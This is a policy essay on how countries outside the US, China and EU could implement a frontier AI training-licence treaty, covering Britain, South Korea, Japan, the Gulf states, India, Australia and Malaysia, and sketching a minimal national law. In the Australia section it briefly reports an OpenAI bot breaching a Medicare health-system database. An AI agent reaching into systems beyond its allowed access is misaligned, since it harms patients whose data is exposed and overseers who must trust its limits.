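The EU, China and the United States each have some frontier AI rules they could amend if they joined a treaty. Most other countries would have to start from something else, such as a testing institute, a general AI law or a register of data centres.

### Britain: a testing institute without legal powers

The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models but has not introduced a bill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules. Officials have no legal right to examine models and no power to halt a release. The country also lacks adequate controls on training and mandatory incident reporting.

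Britain has people who could do the technical work. Its AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to the ministerial statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), made to Parliament. They were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. But AI companies cooperate voluntarily, and ministers had just spent weeks negotiating with them and the US government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models.

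The government worries that a law would endanger this access. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He feared that companies would respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

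Reynolds has a point about release, since Britain depends on foreign models. The point is weaker for a licence to train in Britain, which would not apply to a model that a company trained in Texas and sold in London. Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, but a treaty would largely answer that objection.

The UK's closest thing to a usable statute is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still in the House of Lords in October. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, the bill would require data centres to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator, if their computing equipment draws at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. Ofcom could enter premises, interview staff and impose daily fines.

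A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a commercial site just under 1 megawatt could hold roughly 800 of these chips. At 40% of their peak speed, which is typical for large runs, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks. An in-house site just under 10 megawatts could do it in four days. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, states must account for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

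The notice contains little more than names, addresses and contact details. Ministers could add further categories through secondary legislation, perhaps including the number of AI chips. Adding planned training runs would be harder because the bill is about keeping essential services secure and running, and an operator could argue in court that a customer's training plans are irrelevant to that.

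Ministers proposed two amendments that go further:

- In August they sought power to order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to stop using a supplier's products or to disable equipment already installed, as Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports. This could stop a training run if the chips came from the supplier in question. It fits badly when the problem is the data centre's customer.
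- In October they tabled a clause on AI developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article, describes it as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models. A developer could come within its reach because a power company or a data centre used its model, so an unreleased model with no such customer would probably escape.

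The bill could also make onward reporting harder. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government wants to restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the restriction applied to reports from data centres, Britain could send them to the United States but not to China, and perhaps not to a treaty body.

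The Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it hopes Britain will help to secure during its 2027 G20 presidency. Britain could end up promoting duties that it can't yet carry out under its own law.

Canada set up an AI safety institute in November 2024, but its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed two months later when Parliament was prorogued.

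### South Korea, Japan and other countries with general AI laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, comes closest to a frontier law. Article 32 covers models that are trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and meet some other conditions. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

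The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A training run of any size is not itself a breach, so the ministry could not use this power just because it thought a run was dangerous. A company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), while training its model probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act excludes AI used only for defence or national security.

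South Korea has a head start on treaty licensing because it already has a ministry in charge, a safety institute with a legal basis, and a rule that large foreign AI companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative there. Parliament would have to add advance notice, a licence and much higher penalties, but it could do so by amending one act.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, imposes much lighter duties on companies. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires businesses to cooperate with government measures. Officials can study harmful cases and offer guidance and advice. The act contains no penalties, so a company could decline to describe a training run without breaking any enforceable rule.

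Japanese companies often follow official guidance even when it is not legally binding. The government also subsidises some of the country's AI computing, and it could require recipients to report large training runs. This would be quick and might be enough to fulfil a political promise to exchange information, but it would not cover companies that pay for their own chips.

Taiwan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan adopted general AI laws in late 2025. These laws set out principles or regulate AI according to how people use it, and none requires developers to seek permission before training a large model. A data-centre law can therefore be more useful for implementing a treaty than a general AI law.

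### Where the data centres are going

**The United Arab Emirates** is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, 5,000 times the British reporting threshold. OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025 that they would use the first gigawatt. In **Saudi Arabia**, the state-owned company Humain is building on a similar scale, and Epoch AI estimates that Aramco has already trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

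Neither country has relied on a general AI statute. Their governments own or have close ties to the main local companies, so ministers could probably find out about a large run, or stop one, simply by calling the company. A foreign customer renting chips would have less reason to comply unless the law required it.

The United States imposes the most formal controls on Gulf data centres. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. American officials may therefore know more about some computing in the Gulf than Gulf regulators do. A treaty could build on those conditions, but the companies report to Washington under American law, while the treaty would place the duty to declare on the Gulf states.

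A draft Saudi law from April 2025 would let foreign governments and companies set up data centres in the kingdom and keep some or all of the data there under foreign law. Unless the law made an exception for treaty inspections, inspectors might need a foreign government's permission as well as Saudi Arabia's to enter these data centres.

Looking only at data centres would also miss some Emirati developers. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens:

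6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is nearly four times the limit in the agreement by Scher and colleagues. The institute trained the model on chips rented from Amazon, so a reporting duty on Emirati data centres might not have covered it.

**India** tried something like a licence on 1 March 2024, when its IT ministry told companies to get explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups protested, the legal basis was doubtful, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. Official guidelines from November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for the time being.

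India has an unusually helpful cybersecurity rule. Since 2022, data centres and cloud companies have had to keep records for five years of who their customers are and why they hired the service. If a customer gave "AI training" as the purpose, an official could follow that up. The companies hold these records themselves, however. The rules let the government's cybersecurity team demand information to deal with cyber incidents, but they do not provide for a routine list of training runs.

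**Australia** is the furthest along in planning new law, because of the Medicare breach. In November it announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking mandatory safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Its AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review that suggests a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

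Australia's AI safeguards are still plans. Under the recommendations, officials would consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but there is no rule or start date yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The safeguards would apply to AI companies operating in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). None of the announced duties requires a company to report a training run before it starts.

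The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026) reports that the laws planned for 2027 may also include stricter oversight of data centres. Parliament could add a treaty duty to the same bill by requiring data centre operators to report large training runs, which would be much easier than legislating again after a treaty.

**Malaysia** has a fast-growing cluster of data centres in the state of Johor. Since July 2025, it has required a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips or moves them through the country. Officials can therefore trace chips that leave Malaysia, but the rule does not cover how the chips that stay are used.

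### What the substitute powers miss

| Existing power | What it could do for a treaty | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Trace chips, and technology sent abroad | Training at home on chips already there |
| Planning permission and grid connections | Find large data centres before they open | What customers run in them, and small clusters |
| Cybersecurity and telecoms rules | Identify operators, open buildings to inspectors | Permission to train, and plans for a run |
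| Emergency powers | Stop a run in a crisis | A run that is unlicensed but has caused no crisis |

Emergency powers look the most promising of these because they can be very wide. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make almost any rule that Parliament could. But there must be an emergency that threatens serious damage, and a training run might not qualify just because it lacks a licence. The rules also lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and most large runs last longer than that. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords have asked for a dedicated power to shut down dangerous AI systems, which suggests that they consider the existing powers insufficient.

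Australia can also direct the owners of critical infrastructure, including some data centres, during a serious incident. This power has the same weakness, because officials need an incident before they can use it, whereas a treaty would require them to refuse a licence before anything had gone wrong.

An office could combine several of these powers to find a data centre through its grid connection, learn its customers' names from cybersecurity records and trace its chips through export permits. It would still have no legal authority to tell the developer to wait.

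### The smallest law that would do the job

A state with few developers doesn't need anything as long as the EU AI Act. It could probably meet a licensing treaty's main duties with five provisions:

1. **A ban.** Nobody may start a training run above the treaty's current threshold without a licence. This covers runs on the state's territory, runs abroad by its own companies, and runs by universities and the government.
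2. **Reports from data centres.** Operators must say how many AI chips they have. Before they give a customer enough computing power for a covered run, they must check that the customer has a licence and tell the authority.
3. **A national authority.** A minister designates an existing office, which can demand information, halt a run, and enter a site with international inspectors.
4. **Penalties.** Training without a licence, ignoring an order to stop and filing false reports are offences.
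5. **Declarations.** The office may send what it learns to the treaty body. It may also question anyone it needs to before declaring that there is nothing to report.

A state that expected no large runs could simplify the first provision further by banning them outright instead of licensing them. It would then not need anyone qualified to judge applications. But with a threshold as low as Scher and colleagues', a university researcher with a harmless project would have nowhere to apply.

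The second provision matters because most of these countries have more data-centre operators than developers. Operators know who rents their chips, but they often can't see what a customer is computing. A developer could also split a training run between several cloud companies so that none of them noticed its size. The reports should therefore go to one office, which can add up what a single customer has rented across the country.

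Fines should depend on the cost of the run, because neither a fixed maximum like South Korea's nor a percentage of turnover would deter a well-funded company with no sales. A fine of at least twice the market price of the computing used would grow with the offence, and officials could calculate it from the operator's records.

The value of a nil declaration depends on the threshold. Finishing a run of 10^25 FLOP in three months takes about 3,200 H100s at 40% of peak speed, which draw roughly 4 megawatts. Newer chips would need less power, but an official could still find most candidates by asking electricity companies to list their large customers. A cluster of sixteen H100s, however, draws only about 20 kilowatts, no more than a small restaurant kitchen. An official could not honestly declare that a country had no cluster that small, so the declaration would have to say what the official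 had checked.

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a large data centre. For them, a law of a few pages, based on a model text, and a small office in an existing ministry could be enough. They would still need the ban, because a local company could rent chips abroad and an investor might later offer to build a data centre, when the jobs at stake would make the law harder to pass.

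### Do these countries matter?

Treaty negotiators could arguably leave all these countries for later. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most of the companies that train the most advanced models are also American or Chinese. Even a perfect law in Jordan would cover none of today's largest training runs, but a treaty would cover nearly all of them if the American and Chinese governments enforced it at home.

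A common objection to licensing is that developers would move training to countries without a frontier AI statute. There seems to be no reported case of a developer moving a training run to escape an AI safety law. But no country yet requires a licence to train, so developers have not had that reason to move, and the lack of cases is weak evidence of what they would do under a treaty.

Critics of regulation cite evidence about where companies release finished models rather than where they train them. Smith quotes research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so other causes must explain its 7%, and perhaps much of the EU's 11%.

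Export controls offer a better test, because they have already given Chinese companies a legal reason to train models abroad. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. If each server held eight H100s, the servers could have reached 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres.

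These companies moved to get better chips, and a company that moved to avoid a safety licence would risk more, including its standing with its own government. But the cases show that moving is practical, because a developer can rent an existing data centre and send the data there instead of spending a year or more building one.

Home governments could prevent some of this. A Californian company that rents chips in Malaysia is still American, so Congress could require it to hold an American licence wherever it trains models. The United States could also refuse to export chips to countries outside the treaty. These measures would work less well against a new company founded abroad, or on chips that had already arrived.

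Only a small number of countries have the thousands of advanced chips that a frontier training run needs, either at one site or at a few well-connected ones. The Gulf states, Malaysia, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain are therefore more plausible destinations for a relocated run than most of the 190 or so states that might eventually join the treaty.

For a treaty that applied only to frontier runs, negotiators could concentrate on perhaps a dozen countries besides the United States, China and the EU's members. For the agreement by Scher and colleagues, they would have to consider many more, because a developer could install the 16 chips needed for a covered run in almost any country with a reliable electricity supply.
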